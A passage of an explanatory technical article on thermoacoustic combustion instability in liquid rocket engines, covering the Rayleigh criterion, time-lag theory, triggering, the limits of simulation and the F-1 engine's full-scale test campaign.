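# Combustion instability and the limits of simulating rocket engines before firing them

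## What combustion instability is and why it destroys engines

Combustion instability, also called thermoacoustic instability, is a pressure oscillation in a combustion chamber that the burning itself sustains. Sound waves in the hot gas disturb the flame, which makes its heat release fluctuate. If the extra heat comes at the right point in the cycle, it makes the sound louder. The instability occurs in gas turbines and jet engines as well as liquid rocket engines. In rocket engines, pressure swings as large as the chamber pressure can build up in a fraction of a second and wreck the hardware. Engineers have faced the problem since the liquid rocket programmes of the 1930s. Looking back over the decades since, Juniper and Sujith (2018), in *Sensitivity and Nonlinearity of Thermoacoustic Oscillations*, conclude that these oscillations are hard to predict and that fairly small design changes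 usually eliminate them, but that finding the right change can be ruinously expensive.

### From liquid to flame

A liquid rocket engine burns two propellants, a fuel and an oxidizer. The F-1, five of which powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, burned refined kerosene with liquid oxygen. It is a useful example because its instabilities are unusually well documented. The following details come from Oefelein and Yang (1993), *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*. The pumps delivered about 800 kg of fuel and 1,800 kg of oxygen every second. Most of the fuel first passed through tubes in the combustion chamber's wall to cool it. Both liquids then reached the injector, a thick metal plate that closes the head of the chamber. Its exposed face was 1 m across and full of holes a few millimetres wide. Beyond this plate, the gas burned at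 about 3,570 K and 77 times atmospheric pressure. It left through the nozzle, which narrows to a throat and then flares out, accelerating the gas past the speed of sound.

A good deal happens between the hole and the flame. The F-1's holes came in groups of two or three, angled so that jets of the same liquid collided a short way below the plate. Colliding jets flatten into a fan-shaped sheet, the sheet tears into droplets, the droplets evaporate, and the vapours mix and burn. Single pairs of jets like the F-1's fuel jets made droplets that averaged between 0.15 and 0.5 mm, with the bigger holes making the bigger drops. In kerosene engines the size of the fuel droplets largely sets the rate of burning. (Other engines use coaxial elements, in which one propellant flows down a central tube and the other flows around it.)

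Sound can disturb every one of these steps. A rise in pressure at the plate slows the flow through the holes. Gas sloshing sideways pushes the fuel and oxygen fans out of position relative to each other and changes how fast the droplets break up and evaporate. The heat release changes a little later, because the disturbed propellant still has to evaporate and burn. This delay is called the time lag, and an engine's stability depends heavily on it.

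### How a flame feeds a sound wave

Juniper and Sujith explain the energy supply by comparing the rocket chamber to a piston engine. In the engine, a piston compresses a gas, the gas burns and its pressure rises further, and then it expands and pushes the piston back. The gas does more work expanding than the piston did compressing it, because the heat was added while the gas was compressed. In a rocket chamber, an acoustic wave replaces the piston and a continuous flame replaces the periodic ignition. The wave compresses and expands the gas around the flame, and it also disturbs the flame itself. If the flame then releases more heat than average when the pressure is higher, the gas does more work on the wave than the wave did on the gas. The wave grows unless something dissipates the extra energy.

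This is the Rayleigh criterion, after Lord Rayleigh, who worked out the mechanism in 1878: an oscillation gains energy when extra heat is released while the pressure is high. (It gains just as well when less heat than usual comes off while the pressure is low.) Written as a balance over one cycle, the oscillation grows if

$$\int_{T}\int_{V}\frac{\gamma-1}{\gamma\,\bar p}\;p'(x,t)\,q'(x,t)\;dV\,dt\;>\;\text{acoustic energy lost in the cycle}$$

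Here $p'$ is the pressure's deviation from its mean $\bar p$, $q'$ is the deviation of the heat release per unit volume from its mean, $\gamma$ is the ratio of the gas's specific heats, $V$ is the volume of the chamber and $T$ is the period of the oscillation. The flame drives the wave where $p'$ and $q'$ have the same sign and damps it where their signs differ.

For a smooth oscillation in which the heat lags the pressure by a phase angle $\varphi$, the left side is proportional to $\cos\varphi$. It falls to zero when the lag is a quarter of a cycle, and with a somewhat longer lag the flame damps the oscillation. At 540 Hz, a frequency discussed below, a quarter of a cycle lasts less than half a millisecond.

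The integral covers the whole chamber, and some parts of a flame can drive the oscillation while others damp it. *Effects of flame macrostructures on the combustion dynamics* (2025) maps the product inside the integral, the Rayleigh index, across the flame of a model gas-turbine combustor. With one injector shape, the gas recirculating in the wake of the injector drove the oscillation, while burning in part of the surrounding jet damped it. Narrowing the injector's flare from 90° to 40° raised the total index considerably and shifted the main driving region to the start of the jet and the shear layer beside it. The criterion is exact enough about what has to add up, but to forecast instability with it, a designer must already know how the heat release will fluctuate at every point of the flame before it is lit.

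Rocket engines easily satisfy the inequality. The left side is large because liquid rockets have a power density of up to 50 GW per cubic metre, according to Juniper and Sujith, compared with 1 GW for solid rockets and 0.1 GW for jet engines. The losses on the right side are small. Kaess and Braun's *Simulating Acoustic Combustion Chamber Eigenmodes to Facilitate Combustion Stability in Rocket Engines* describes the chamber as acoustically a fairly closed volume with low dissipation. Large oscillations can therefore sustain themselves when the flame turns only about 0.1% of its heat into sound, which at 50 GW per cubic metre is 50 MW of acoustic power per cubic metre.

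A small oscillation grows by a roughly constant proportion per cycle. Its growth rate measures how fast it grows, and is negative if the oscillation dies away. Suppose a 540 Hz wave gains 5% per cycle. It would grow from 1% of the chamber pressure to 100% in about 95 cycles, which takes less than a fifth of a second. In practice, the growth stops once the losses match the gain, and the engine settles into a steady oscillation called the limit cycle. This oscillation can still be dangerously large. In the F-1 with a flat-faced injector, the swings typically reached about 150% of the mean chamber pressure.

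### Chug, buzz, screech and pogo

Rocket engineers sort instabilities mainly by frequency, because it helps identify which parts of the engine are involved in the loop. Hulka's talk from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, *Chug and Buzz …. The Neglected and Disrespected Combustion Instabilities*, describes the usual scheme.

Chug is low-frequency combustion instability. The pressure rises and falls throughout the chamber at once, with no wave pattern, and the feed system is part of the feedback loop. When chamber pressure rises, less propellant flows in through the injector. After the time lag, the flame has less propellant to burn, so the pressure drops and propellant surges in again. Hulka finds chug in almost every engine programme, mostly during startup and shutdown. Often it is a nuisance that loosens fittings and breaks instruments.

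Screech, the high-frequency kind, involves the chamber's acoustic modes, which are the patterns in which the gas naturally oscillates, each at its own frequency. Screech is the kind that destroys engines, and "combustion instability" used alone usually refers to it. Hulka acknowledges that it no longer happens very often.

Buzz lies in between. A wave moves in the chamber, often at a frequency slightly off that of any chamber mode, and tends to emerge slowly from ordinary combustion noise. Hulka traces it to resonances inside the injector. In one variety, the oxygen tubes of coaxial elements resonate like organ pipes. This happened in the J-2S, a development of the Saturn V's upper-stage engine. Its pressure swung by about 150 psi (some ten atmospheres) and vibration reached up to 1,000 times the acceleration of gravity, until engineers put inserts into the tubes. In the other variety, the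 injector cavities resonate together with a lengthwise mode of the chamber. The term is used loosely, though, and Oefelein and Yang apply it to a weak 500 Hz oscillation in the F-1 that did have the form of a chamber mode. That oscillation seldom did harm by itself, but in poorly damped chambers it could set off violent instability.

Different types of instability can also occur together. One of Hulka's test records shows both a chug at 165 Hz and a screech at 4,490 Hz, so an engineer can't assume that a chug is just harmless start-up behaviour.

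Pogo is a different problem, although popular accounts often confuse it with the others. *Analysis of POGO stability* (Rubin, 1972) defines it as a self-excited lengthwise vibration that arises when the vehicle's structure interacts with its propulsion system. It was named after the child's pogo stick because the two ends of the rocket moved in opposite directions in the early cases. In a newsgroup post about the Saturn V, *Re: Apollo Design Steps*, Henry Spencer (1997) writes that pogo is extremely common in large rockets without suppressors, but that the F-1's serious trouble was acoustic. The difference matters for testing because pogo involves the vehicle's structure, which is absent when an engine is fired on a test stand.

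### How the damage happens

Screech destroys engines by overheating the chamber walls. It also makes the thrust fluctuate, but Spencer regards that as a relatively minor problem. Nearly all liquid-fuel engines keep a layer of cooler, fuel-rich gas flowing along the chamber wall. When an acoustic wave makes the gas slosh, it strips this layer away and exposes the metal to the full heat of the flame. Spencer says that heat transfer rises by "literally orders of magnitude" and that the walls typically burn through in a fraction of a second, even with fuel running through them as coolant.

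Hulka reports a smaller increase in heat flux for the 4,490 Hz case, 11-fold at the injector end of the chamber and 1.8-fold at the throat. No cooling system has enough margin for an 11-fold increase, so even this can destroy an engine. The concentration of heating near the injector also fits where the hardware tends to fail. Hulka shows damaged inserts in the injector elements after another such event, and in the first full-scale F-1 injector tests, every spontaneous instability burned the injector face, leaving erosion patterns that suggested strong radial gas motion along the plate.

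Vibration can also damage parts well away from the flame. Spencer describes how the F-1 programme lost engine 008 in June 1962, though he cautions that he had never seen a detailed account in a readily accessible source. Halfway through the engine's third test, an instability shook it so hard that its high-pressure fuel pipes burst. The leak reduced the fuel reaching the chamber, which left excess oxygen in the mixture, and also removed most of the cooling. The metal walls of the chamber and nozzle then caught fire.

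### The frequency, calculated and measured

The most destructive mode in a round chamber is usually the first tangential mode, in which the pressure swings from one side to the other or spins around the axis. Its frequency is about the easiest thing to calculate in the whole subject. Take a cylinder with rigid walls, full of uniform gas at rest, and look for waves that do not vary along its length. The pressure then follows

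$$p'(r,\theta,t)\propto J_1(kr)\,\cos\theta\,\cos(2\pi f t),\qquad k=\frac{2\pi f}{c}$$

where $r$ is the distance from the axis, $\theta$ the angle around it, $c$ the speed of sound and $J_1$ a Bessel function, the round-chamber counterpart of a sine wave. Gas cannot move through the wall, so the slope of $J_1$ must be zero there. That first happens at $kr=1.841$, and with the wall at $r=D/2$ the frequency comes out as

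$$f=\frac{1.841\,c}{\pi D}$$

The same formula applies to higher modes, with a constant of 3.054 for the second tangential mode and 3.832 for the first radial mode, in which the gas moves between the axis and the wall. In a chamber 1 m wide with a speed of sound near 1,200 m/s, roughly that of burnt kerosene and oxygen, the frequencies are about 700 Hz for the first tangential mode, 1,170 Hz for the second tangential and 1,460 Hz for the first radial.

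Doubling the diameter halves all of these frequencies, and Spencer says this is why big engines are more prone to instability than small ones. In his account, which he says is somewhat oversimplified, the injector's details determine the range of frequencies at which the flame responds strongly. A small chamber's modes all lie above that range, while a large chamber's lowest modes fall within it.

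With a flat injector face, the F-1 oscillated at 538 Hz according to Oefelein and Yang, almost a quarter below the formula's 700 Hz. The formula would give 538 Hz only with a speed of sound of about 920 m/s. Adding baffles, walls that stand out from the injector face and divide the region near it into compartments, lowered the frequency further, to between 440 and 460 Hz, in a chamber of the same width.

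The simple formula leaves out several things that could account for this. Kaess and Braun, who worked on engines at Airbus Safran Launchers, note that the gas properties vary through the chamber as the propellants burn, and that the gas accelerates to supersonic speed on its way out, so an analysis that assumes slow flow does not hold. They had to run a separate flow simulation to get the gas properties before they could compute the modes. In *Experimental Investigation of an Acoustic Liner with Variable Cavity Depth*, a NASA experiment on a hydrogen-oxygen engine, Phillips found that accounting for the speed of the gas along the chamber made the calculated frequency match the one in the engine's noise just before it went unstable. Oefelein and Yang add that conditions near the wall change the time a spinning wave takes to go round, and that sprays pushed together there raise the density.

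In one F-1 test series, the oscillation frequency changed a lot while the chamber diameter stayed the same. Engineers removed the outermost rings of holes from an injector without baffles, which left a wide gap between the spray and the wall. The chamber then oscillated at 700 Hz. This matches the textbook value calculated with a rounded speed of sound, perhaps because the spray was out of the way. But the match could be luck, and Oefelein and Yang describe the oscillation only as a tangential mode.

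Other engines show similar gaps between predicted and measured frequencies. In one of Hulka's tests, a 4,490 Hz screech was at 89% of the frequency that theory gives for fully burnt gas. In another, the engine went unstable at 378 Hz, although every model of the chamber predicted a first lengthwise mode near 500 Hz. An error of 10 or 25% may be tolerable for recognising a mode in a test record. Predicting whether an engine will be stable is harder, and the formula can't do it because it leaves out the injector and the flame. It gives the same answer for an engine that damps every disturbance as for one that will burn through its wall.

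Whether a wave grows depends on the Rayleigh integral, which is calculated from the pressure and heat release throughout the chamber. In principle, a computer could calculate both by simulating the flow and burning in enough detail. Gatza and Huang (2026), in *Component-Based Reduced-Order Modeling Framework for Rocket Combustion Dynamics in Multi-Injector Configurations*, write that such simulations remain "far out of reach" for large engines, and they try to reduce the computation required. Testing components is cheaper than testing engines, but Juniper and Sujith report that component tests, even combined with analysis, rarely predict the instabilities that later appear in full combustors and complete engines. In 1993, Oefelein and Yang wrote that data from full-scale firings were still the largest and most reliable body of knowledge for designers. The practical question is which facts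 about a new engine a designer can now compute beforehand and which still require a hot fire, a test in which the engine burns propellant on a stand.

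## Why small errors change the predicted outcome

The time lag determines whether the extra heat from a disturbed flame arrives when the pressure is high or low. Rocket engineers built a theory around this lag in the 1940s and 1950s that is simple enough to work through by hand. Doing so shows how a forecast can fail even when engineers understand the mechanism.

### The time lag

In October 1941 Martin Summerfield was testing a small rocket motor at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California that burned gasoline with nitric acid and produced 1,000 pounds of thrust. It would start smoothly and then turn rough, and after five or ten seconds the pressure often swung so hard that the chamber bolts broke before anyone could shut off the propellants. In *A Theory of Unstable Combustion in Liquid Propellant Rocket Systems* (1951), Summerfield explained this by a delay between a change in propellant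 flow and the resulting change in chamber pressure. The idea came out of discussions with the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán.

Suppose a chamber is designed to run at 300 psi (about 20 atmospheres) and the feed system supplies propellant at 500 psi, which leaves 200 psi to drive it through the injector. The flow varies as the square root of that difference. If the chamber pressure briefly dips to 200 psi, the difference rises to 300 psi and the flow rises by 22%. One time lag later, the extra propellant burns and raises the chamber pressure to 367 psi. That cuts the flow to 81% of its design value, and after another lag the pressure falls to 244 psi. The disturbance is dying away, since the pressure has departed from 300 psi by 100, 67 and then 56 psi. With a feed pressure of only 400 psi, the same dip to 200 psi is followed by a rise to 424 psi and then a fall to zero. At 450 psi, small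 swings neither grow nor shrink.

Summerfield's full analysis adds the inertia of the liquid in the feed lines and the volume of the chamber. It gives the rule that this instability cannot occur if the pressure drop across the injector is more than half the chamber pressure. A shorter lag also helps. In 1941 the team replaced the gasoline with aniline, which reacts faster with the acid, and the motor ran smoothly with no other change.

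All of this applies only to chug, because Summerfield assumed that the pressure is the same everywhere in the chamber. For screech, he suspected that the lag varies with the pressure, but he did not know how. The only remedy he could suggest was to try arbitrary changes in the pattern of burning.

The Princeton engineers Luigi Crocco and Sin-I Cheng proposed a relation a few years later in *Theory of Combustion Instability in Liquid Propellant Rocket Motors*. They replaced the gradual change from liquid to hot gas with a single step, in which an element of propellant releases no gas until its time lag has passed and then turns into hot gas all at once. They did this because a quantitative account of the intermediate steps was "impossible at present", and a single step needed only one number for when the change happened and another for where.

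The lag also had to respond to the sound wave. Sirignano (2015), in *Driving Mechanisms for Combustion Instability*, gives the assumption in its compact form. An element burns once it has accumulated a fixed amount of exposure to pressure:

$$\int_{t-\tau}^{t}p(t')^{\,n}\,dt'=\text{constant}$$

When the pressure is high, the element reaches that amount sooner. The lag shortens, and propellant that entered over a longer stretch of time burns in a shorter one. For small oscillations and a steady supply of propellant, the change in heat release works out as

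$$\frac{q'(t)}{\bar q}=n\,\frac{p'(t)-p'(t-\tau)}{\bar p}$$

The interaction index $n$ sets how strongly the burning responds. The drive is strongest when the lag is half a period, because the pressure one lag earlier was as far below the mean as the current pressure is above it, so the two terms add together.

Nobody could calculate $n$ and $\tau$ for a new injector, so engineers had to find them from tests for each choice of propellants and injector. Martinez-Sanchez's *Lecture 23*, from an MIT course on rocket propulsion, therefore describes the theory more as a way to correlate observed stability limits with a few intuitively chosen parameters than as a detailed physical account. Sirignano, who worked with Crocco at Princeton, recalls that Crocco thought of it as a heuristic to use until people understood unsteady combustion better. Sirignano also points out that the theory strictly fails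 if $n$ or $\tau$ has to change with frequency to fit the data, and that this has happened.

### A tube that can be solved by hand

Juniper and Sujith use a still simpler version to show where the sensitivity comes from. In it the flame responds to the velocity of the gas at some point upstream:

$$q(t)=n\,u(t-\tau)$$

They put this flame in a tube open at both ends. The gas is uniform and has no mean flow, and nothing dissipates the sound. The flame is a thin sheet at position $x_f$ and responds to the velocity at $x_m$, with both positions measured as fractions of the tube's length. The unit of time is the time sound takes to travel the length of the tube. Without the flame, the $k$-th acoustic mode then has an angular frequency of $k\pi$ and a period of $2/k$.

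Now add a weak flame. Each mode affects the others only at second order, so they can take the modes one at a time. If the oscillation varies as $e^{st}$, the real part of $s$ is the growth rate and the imaginary part is the frequency. The equations for momentum and energy reduce to

$$s^2+2k\pi\beta\,e^{-s\tau}+(k\pi)^2=0,\qquad \beta=\frac{\gamma-1}{\gamma}\,n\,\cos(k\pi x_m)\sin(k\pi x_f)$$

The first and last terms on their own describe a pure tone that neither grows nor decays. The middle term is the flame, and $e^{-s\tau}$ is its delay. Since the flame is weak, $s$ must lie close to $ik\pi$. Substituting $s=ik\pi+s_1$ and dropping everything smaller than first order leaves

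$$s_1=i\beta e^{-ik\pi\tau}=\beta\sin(k\pi\tau)+i\beta\cos(k\pi\tau)$$

So the growth rate is $\beta\sin(k\pi\tau)$. When $\beta$ is positive, the velocity peaks a quarter of a cycle before the pressure, so a lag of a quarter of a cycle brings the heat into step with the pressure and the oscillation grows fastest. With a lag of half a cycle, the flame does no net work on the wave, and with a slightly longer lag it takes energy out.

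For the first mode ($k=1$) with $\beta$ positive, the growth rate is $+0.156\beta$ at $\tau=0.95$ and $-0.156\beta$ at $\tau=1.05$. Increasing the lag by about 10% turns a growing oscillation into a decaying one. For the F-1's 540 Hz oscillation, this would mean increasing the lag from 0.88 to 0.97 milliseconds.

An error in the flame's strength can do the same. Juniper and Sujith list typical values for several laboratory flames. One of them, a swirling flame that burns liquid fuel, has a lag of 1.00 in these units and a $\beta$ of up to 0.29. The sine formula puts that flame exactly on the boundary between growth and decay. But 0.29 isn't very small, and a flame that strong also lowers the oscillation's frequency. Solving the original equation for $\beta=0.29$ moves the boundary to a lag of about 1.11, which leaves the flame well inside the unstable region.

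Higher modes are even more sensitive. For $k=5$ the sign of the growth rate flips each time the lag changes by 0.2, and small shifts in the flame's position also matter more. Juniper and Sujith warn against taking this too literally because their tube has no damping, whereas viscosity and the narrowing walls of a rocket nozzle damp high frequencies in particular. Even so, a chamber has many lightly damped modes, and the designer must find a shape that keeps them all stable over the engine's whole operating range.

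Another kind of sensitivity appears where two modes have nearly the same frequency and growth rate. When they coincide exactly, they form a double root, which moves a long way when disturbed. For example, the equation $s^2=\delta$ has a double root at zero when $\delta=0$. Raising $\delta$ to 0.0001 moves the roots to $\pm0.01$, a hundred times as far. In the model tube these coincidences lie on the lines $\beta\tau=\pm1/e$, or about $\pm0.37$, and near them the growth rate is extremely sensitive to every parameter in the model. Three of the six systems in Juniper and Sujith's list reach values of $\beta\tau$ beyond this, so the coincidences are within the practical range, though none of the six is a rocket. It is harder to judge from the tube how much they matter for an engine. At the exact coincidence the growth rate is $-1/\tau$, so the oscillation dies away quickly, but a small error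 can move such a mode a long way towards growth.

### What the lag depends on

The formula is sensitive to $n$ and $\tau$, and the measurements that Juniper and Sujith collect suggest that both are hard to know precisely. Durox and colleagues changed how a flame was attached to its burner, at a single operating condition, and the lag changed by a factor of 2.8. Prieur and colleagues changed the angle of the cup around a swirl injector, and the lag changed by a factor of 1.5. In an experiment by Ćosić and colleagues, a 3% change in fuel flow changed the strength of a gas flame's response by more than 30% and its phase by up to 20 degrees. For comparison, the step from 0.95 to 1.05 in the worked example is a phase change of 18 degrees. Swings of a few per cent in fuel flow are not unusual in an engine, so a flame near the boundary could cross it during an ordinary run.

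Liquid sprays are worse, because more has to happen before the propellant burns. Sirignano treats the lag as a sum,

$$\tau=\tau_{\text{atomization}}+\tau_{\text{vaporization}}+\tau_{\text{mixing}}+\tau_{\text{reaction}}$$

in which the slowest step dominates. At rocket temperatures and pressures the chemistry is usually fast. For hydrocarbon fuels the slow step is vaporization, and what holds that up is the time it takes to heat the inside of each droplet. Breakup of the jets takes only 10 to 100 microseconds, which sounds negligible, but it determines how big the droplets are. The vaporization time rises as the droplet's radius to a power between one and two. An error of 10% in the droplet size therefore becomes an error of 10 to 21% in the slowest part of the lag, and in the tube about 10% was enough to reverse the outcome.

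By the same rule, the largest average droplets from the F-1's fuel jets would take between three and eleven times as long to evaporate as the smallest. A spray therefore has a range of lags, and the sound wave changes that range while the engine runs.

Engineers can find $n$ and $\tau$ for a real engine by measuring them or by simulating the flame. Juniper and Sujith say that the experiment has to use a faithful copy of the engine at realistic operating conditions, and that the simulation has to capture every feedback mechanism. They say that this can work for gas flames but is difficult to extend to liquid fuels. In his 2017 talk *Extreme sensitivity in Thermoacoustics*, Juniper said that the growth rate depends on parameters that researchers cannot always measure or simulate reliably, so a model of an engine may have a systematic error however carefully its users run it.

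### A chamber with two stable states

Some chambers damp any disturbance below a certain size, but a larger one starts an oscillation that sustains itself. Crocco and Cheng described this effect, called triggering, in their opening chapter, but left it out of their theory because its physics was obscure and the mathematics very difficult.

Sirignano distinguishes operating conditions where every disturbance decays, conditions where every disturbance grows, including the engine's ordinary noise, and a bistable zone between them. In the bistable zone, smooth burning and a violent limit cycle are both stable, and the size of the disturbance determines which one the chamber ends up in.

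About the simplest equation with this behaviour, for an oscillation of amplitude $A$, is

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-\sigma A+aA^3-bA^5$$

with $\sigma$, $a$ and $b$ all positive and $a$ large enough. The first term is the net damping of small oscillations. The second is extra driving that appears as the oscillation gets bigger, and the third eventually stops the growth. There are two amplitudes, apart from zero, at which the terms cancel. The lower one is the threshold. An oscillation that starts just below it decays to nothing, while one that starts just above it climbs to the upper value, which is the limit cycle.

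A linear calculation keeps only the first term. This is a good approximation for small disturbances, because at an amplitude of 0.01, $A^3$ is one ten-thousandth of $A$. But the calculation then predicts decay at any amplitude and gives no sign that a threshold exists, so an engineer could correctly compute a negative growth rate for an engine that will destroy itself after a hard start. Linear theory also can't predict the size of the limit cycle.

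Sirignano describes a simulation he and Popov ran of a chamber burning gaseous methane and oxygen at a mean pressure of 200 atmospheres. Disturbances below 20 atmospheres died away, while larger ones grew towards a limit cycle of 154 atmospheres. Growth and decay are slow near the threshold, and the main runs covered only 12 oscillation cycles, but sample runs of up to 120 cycles gave the same outcome. The model was two-dimensional and used a simplified flame at each injector, so the figures illustrate how the outcome can depend on the size of the disturbance but shouldn't be taken as limits for a particular engine.

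Near the edge of the linearly unstable region, the threshold rises as the square root of the distance from that edge, according to the theories that Sirignano reviews. The threshold is zero at the edge, and quadrupling a chamber's distance from it only doubles the disturbance the chamber can tolerate. Any error in $n$ or $\tau$ that misplaces the edge will therefore also misplace the threshold.

Disturbances of equal energy but different shape can also have different results. Juniper and Sujith call the weakest disturbance that still leads to the limit cycle the "minimal seed". It first grows temporarily through interactions between modes, then settles into the sustained oscillation. In some systems, background noise can grow enough in this way to trigger the instability without any external disturbance. Once the oscillation has started, returning to the previous operating condition may not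 stop it, because it persists until conditions leave the bistable zone.

Specialists disagree about which nonlinear effects a model needs to reproduce triggering. Fred Culick of Caltech argued that nonlinear gas waves were not enough and that the combustion also had to respond nonlinearly. Caltech analyses that expanded the equations to second and third order never produced triggering. Sirignano rejects this conclusion, citing Princeton calculations from the 1960s that found bistable zones with a combustion response that was linear to a first approximation. He suggests that the Caltech work may have used the wrong operating conditions, a poor model or a chamber with no bistable zone. A modeller who leaves out a necessary term could therefore miss the triggering threshold without noticing.

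*Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (Sreelatha, Radhakrishnan and Sujith, 2026) shows that how a system reaches an operating condition can matter as much as the condition itself. The experiment used a Rijke tube, a standard laboratory device in which a heater inside an open pipe makes the air hum. The tube was a metre long, with a slow stream of air and an electrically heated steel grid a quarter of the way along. The researchers first raised the voltage in small steps, waiting four minutes at each. The hum began at 2.26 volts. When they lowered the voltage, the hum did not stop until 2.08 volts, so between those two values the tube could be either silent or loud.

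The experimenters then raised the voltage to 2.16 volts, inside this range, in two ways. When they raised it slowly, at 3 millivolts per second, the tube stayed quiet. When they jumped from 0.50 to 2.16 volts in 0.3 milliseconds, the pressure fluctuations rose from 4 to 300 pascals and stayed there. Each method gave the same result in all ten trials. The voltage never reached the value at which the hum starts by itself.

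Their explanation is that the jump drives the grid's temperature past a critical value even though the voltage stays below its own critical value. This comes from a mathematical model, because thermocouples respond too slowly to check it. A smooth stream of air over a hot grid is also very different from a rocket flame. Still, rocket engines do start abruptly, and Sirignano notes that a rapid start sometimes triggers an instability before the engine reaches steady running. A stability map drawn only from steady conditions would not show this, so the model also has to simulate the start-up correctly.

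Other disturbances Sirignano mentions are a sudden change in operating conditions, a temporary blockage in an injector and a stray vortex at an injector's exit. Nobody can list in advance every disturbance an engine will undergo, which is one reason engineers run bomb tests, in which they set off small explosive charges in the chamber.

### Chaos, uncertain inputs and missing physics

Several difficulties make combustion instability hard to predict, though people often attribute them all to the chaos of turbulence. More computing power would reduce some of these difficulties more than others.

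Turbulence is chaotic, so two simulations of the same chamber that differ at first in a single eddy will soon have different eddies everywhere. However, a designer doesn't need to know where the eddies are. The growth rate is a property of the average flow and its response to sound, and averages can be reproducible even when the details aren't. Similarly, nobody can forecast the weather in Paris for a particular day next July, but it's safe to say that July will be warmer than January.

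The oscillation itself can also be chaotic. Juniper and Sujith show simulations of a flat flame in a duct in which the pressure repeats every cycle, every second cycle, or never quite repeats, and the behaviour switches abruptly as the flame's position changes. Sujith (2020), in *Application of Dynamical Systems Theory and Complex Systems Theory to Combustion Instability*, found similar behaviour in data from a model rocket combustor at Purdue University. The combustor became unstable through a series of bursts, then switched at random between a pattern that repeated every three cycles and one that repeated every four. This makes the exact waveform hard to forecast, though an engineer could usually still forecast that the engine will be unstable.

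The bistable zone is an exception. A chance fluctuation there can push the chamber over the threshold, so the forecast should be a probability. Juniper and Sujith report, however, that the bistable range shrinks as the noise increases, and in one study it disappeared when the noise was strong. More computing power helps by allowing longer runs, which give better averages, and repeated runs, which give the odds of a rare event.

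The formula $\beta\sin(k\pi\tau)$ is deterministic, so if the lag is 10% off, the answer may be wrong every time, and repeating the run with the same lag won't reveal the error. A faster computer helps in part. It can run the model across the whole range of plausible lags and droplet sizes to find how many cases go unstable, which reflects the uncertainty better than a yes or no. It can also compute the lag from the flow instead of taking it as given. But for a real engine, finding the plausible range requires measuring the injector as built and the spray it actually makes. If half of the cases come out unstable, the result shows only that the measurements aren't good enough to predict whether the engine will be stable.

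For this reason Juniper and Sujith recommend automated experiments alongside better models. Researchers would learn the parameters on a heavily instrumented laboratory rig, then update them on rigs that resemble the engine more and more closely. Juniper's talk describes inferring a model's parameters from many thousands of such experiments. The approach is promising for features that the small rig shares with the engine, but the rig is least likely to reproduce the spray under full pressure.

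A simulation can also predict the wrong outcome because it leaves out a physical process. Many engines run at pressures above oxygen's critical point, where the distinction between liquid and gas starts to disappear, and the surface tension of an oxygen droplet falls towards zero as its surface heats up. Delplanque and Sirignano calculated that the passing gas then strips liquid off the droplet and shortens its life at least tenfold. This raises the frequency at which the droplets respond most strongly to well above the common modes of a hydrogen-oxygen chamber. They suggest that this may be why such engines have been more stable than those burning storable propellants. A model that leaves out the stripping would put the peak response at a much lower frequency, and refining its grid would not correct the error.

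More computing power would help with only some of the missing physics. The breakup of a jet follows from known equations of fluid motion, and modellers approximate it because solving them for every droplet takes too much computation, so a large enough computer would shrink that gap. But it would not correct errors in the properties of a mixture near its critical point, which Sirignano calls a challenge to evaluate. If those values are wrong, the simulation will predict the wrong spray even if it solves the equations very accurately.

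Modelers can also easily mistake missing physics for an uncertain input. If their model omits a process, they can often still match a known test by adjusting $n$ and $\tau$. The fitted values then hide the error, and may work for that engine but fail for the next one, where the omitted process has a different effect. Sirignano notes that $n$ and $\tau$ have sometimes had to vary with frequency, which looks like a sign of missing physics. Matching a past firing is therefore much weaker evidence for a model than an a priori prediction, which is made before anyone knows the result.

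### Why small changes can also cure the problem

A stubborn instability on the test stand doesn't necessarily mean that the basic design is bad, because the same sensitivity can help engineers fix it. A 10% change in the lag can also make growing oscillations decay. Summerfield's team did this with a different fuel. Juniper and Sujith list other fixes, such as shielding the injectors with baffles, adding resonators that absorb sound, or changing the injector so that the lag falls elsewhere in the cycle.

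It is hard to know which small change to make, because a change that stabilizes one mode can destabilize another. In the worked example, lengthening the lag from 0.95 to 1.05 stabilized the first mode. If the second mode's $\beta$ is also positive, the same change moves its growth rate from $-0.31\beta$ to $+0.31\beta$, so in a tube without damping the second mode starts to grow. Real damping makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

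Juniper and Sujith say that engineers have tended to make such changes ad hoc, usually once the full engine is on test. They would like engineers to choose the changes systematically. Adjoint methods provide part of the mathematics for this, giving the effect of every design parameter on a growth rate in a single calculation. But the result depends on the model's accuracy, and a wrong lag can reverse the sign of the recommended change. The F-1's engineers had no model they could trust to recommend small changes, so they had to find them by firing the engine.

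## What the F-1's full-scale firings found

Rocketdyne, which built the F-1, fired full-size F-1 hardware about 3,200 times while developing the engine. About 2,000 of those tests were part of Project First, which ran from October 1962 to September 1966. According to Rocketdyne's own *History*, the project had two goals. The first was to produce, on schedule, a dynamically stable F-1, meaning one that returns to smooth burning after a large disturbance. The second was to find out which design features make an engine stable.

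Oefelein and Yang later gathered the full-scale results into one database. Engineers tried 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 baffle layouts, but 1,778 of the 1,976 tests they list used two closely related hole patterns with one size of baffle (13 compartments, 7.6 cm long). Eight of the 14 patterns got four tests or fewer. The campaign is therefore strong evidence about only one family of injectors.

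### Forty-four tests and three baselines

Engineers ran the first 44 full-scale injector tests between January 1959 and May 1960. They had based the injector on that of the E-1, an earlier engine with less than a third of the F-1's thrust, and fired it in heavy, cheap hardware. In 20 of the tests, combustion became unstable without any deliberate disturbance, and the chamber pressure swung by well over 100% of its mean. They based the next injectors on the H-1's, a smaller engine that had performed better in component tests.

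McCutcheon (2021), in *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, writes that the F-1 first ran at its rated thrust for the full duration on 26 May 1962. But on 28 June, combustion instability destroyed an engine. Ten more instabilities followed, two of which also destroyed the engine.

Project First started from three baseline injectors. Two shared a hole pattern called 5U, in which fuel jets met in pairs and oxygen jets in threes. One of these had a flat face and the other had baffles. The third, the double-row cluster, also had baffles, but its holes were smaller and arranged in double rows. In all three, fuel and oxygen entered at about the same speed, between 46 and 51 m/s.

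| Baseline injector | Frequency | Pressure swing (% of mean) | Stability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5U, flat | 538 Hz | 150 | 15 |
| 5U, baffled | 460 Hz | 65 | 39 |
| Double-row cluster, baffled | 454 Hz | 400 | 7 |

All three started oscillating spontaneously and kept oscillating until engineers cut off the propellants. A swing of 400% of the mean is about 300 atmospheres. Pressure can't fall below zero, so most of that swing must have been a sharp upward spike.

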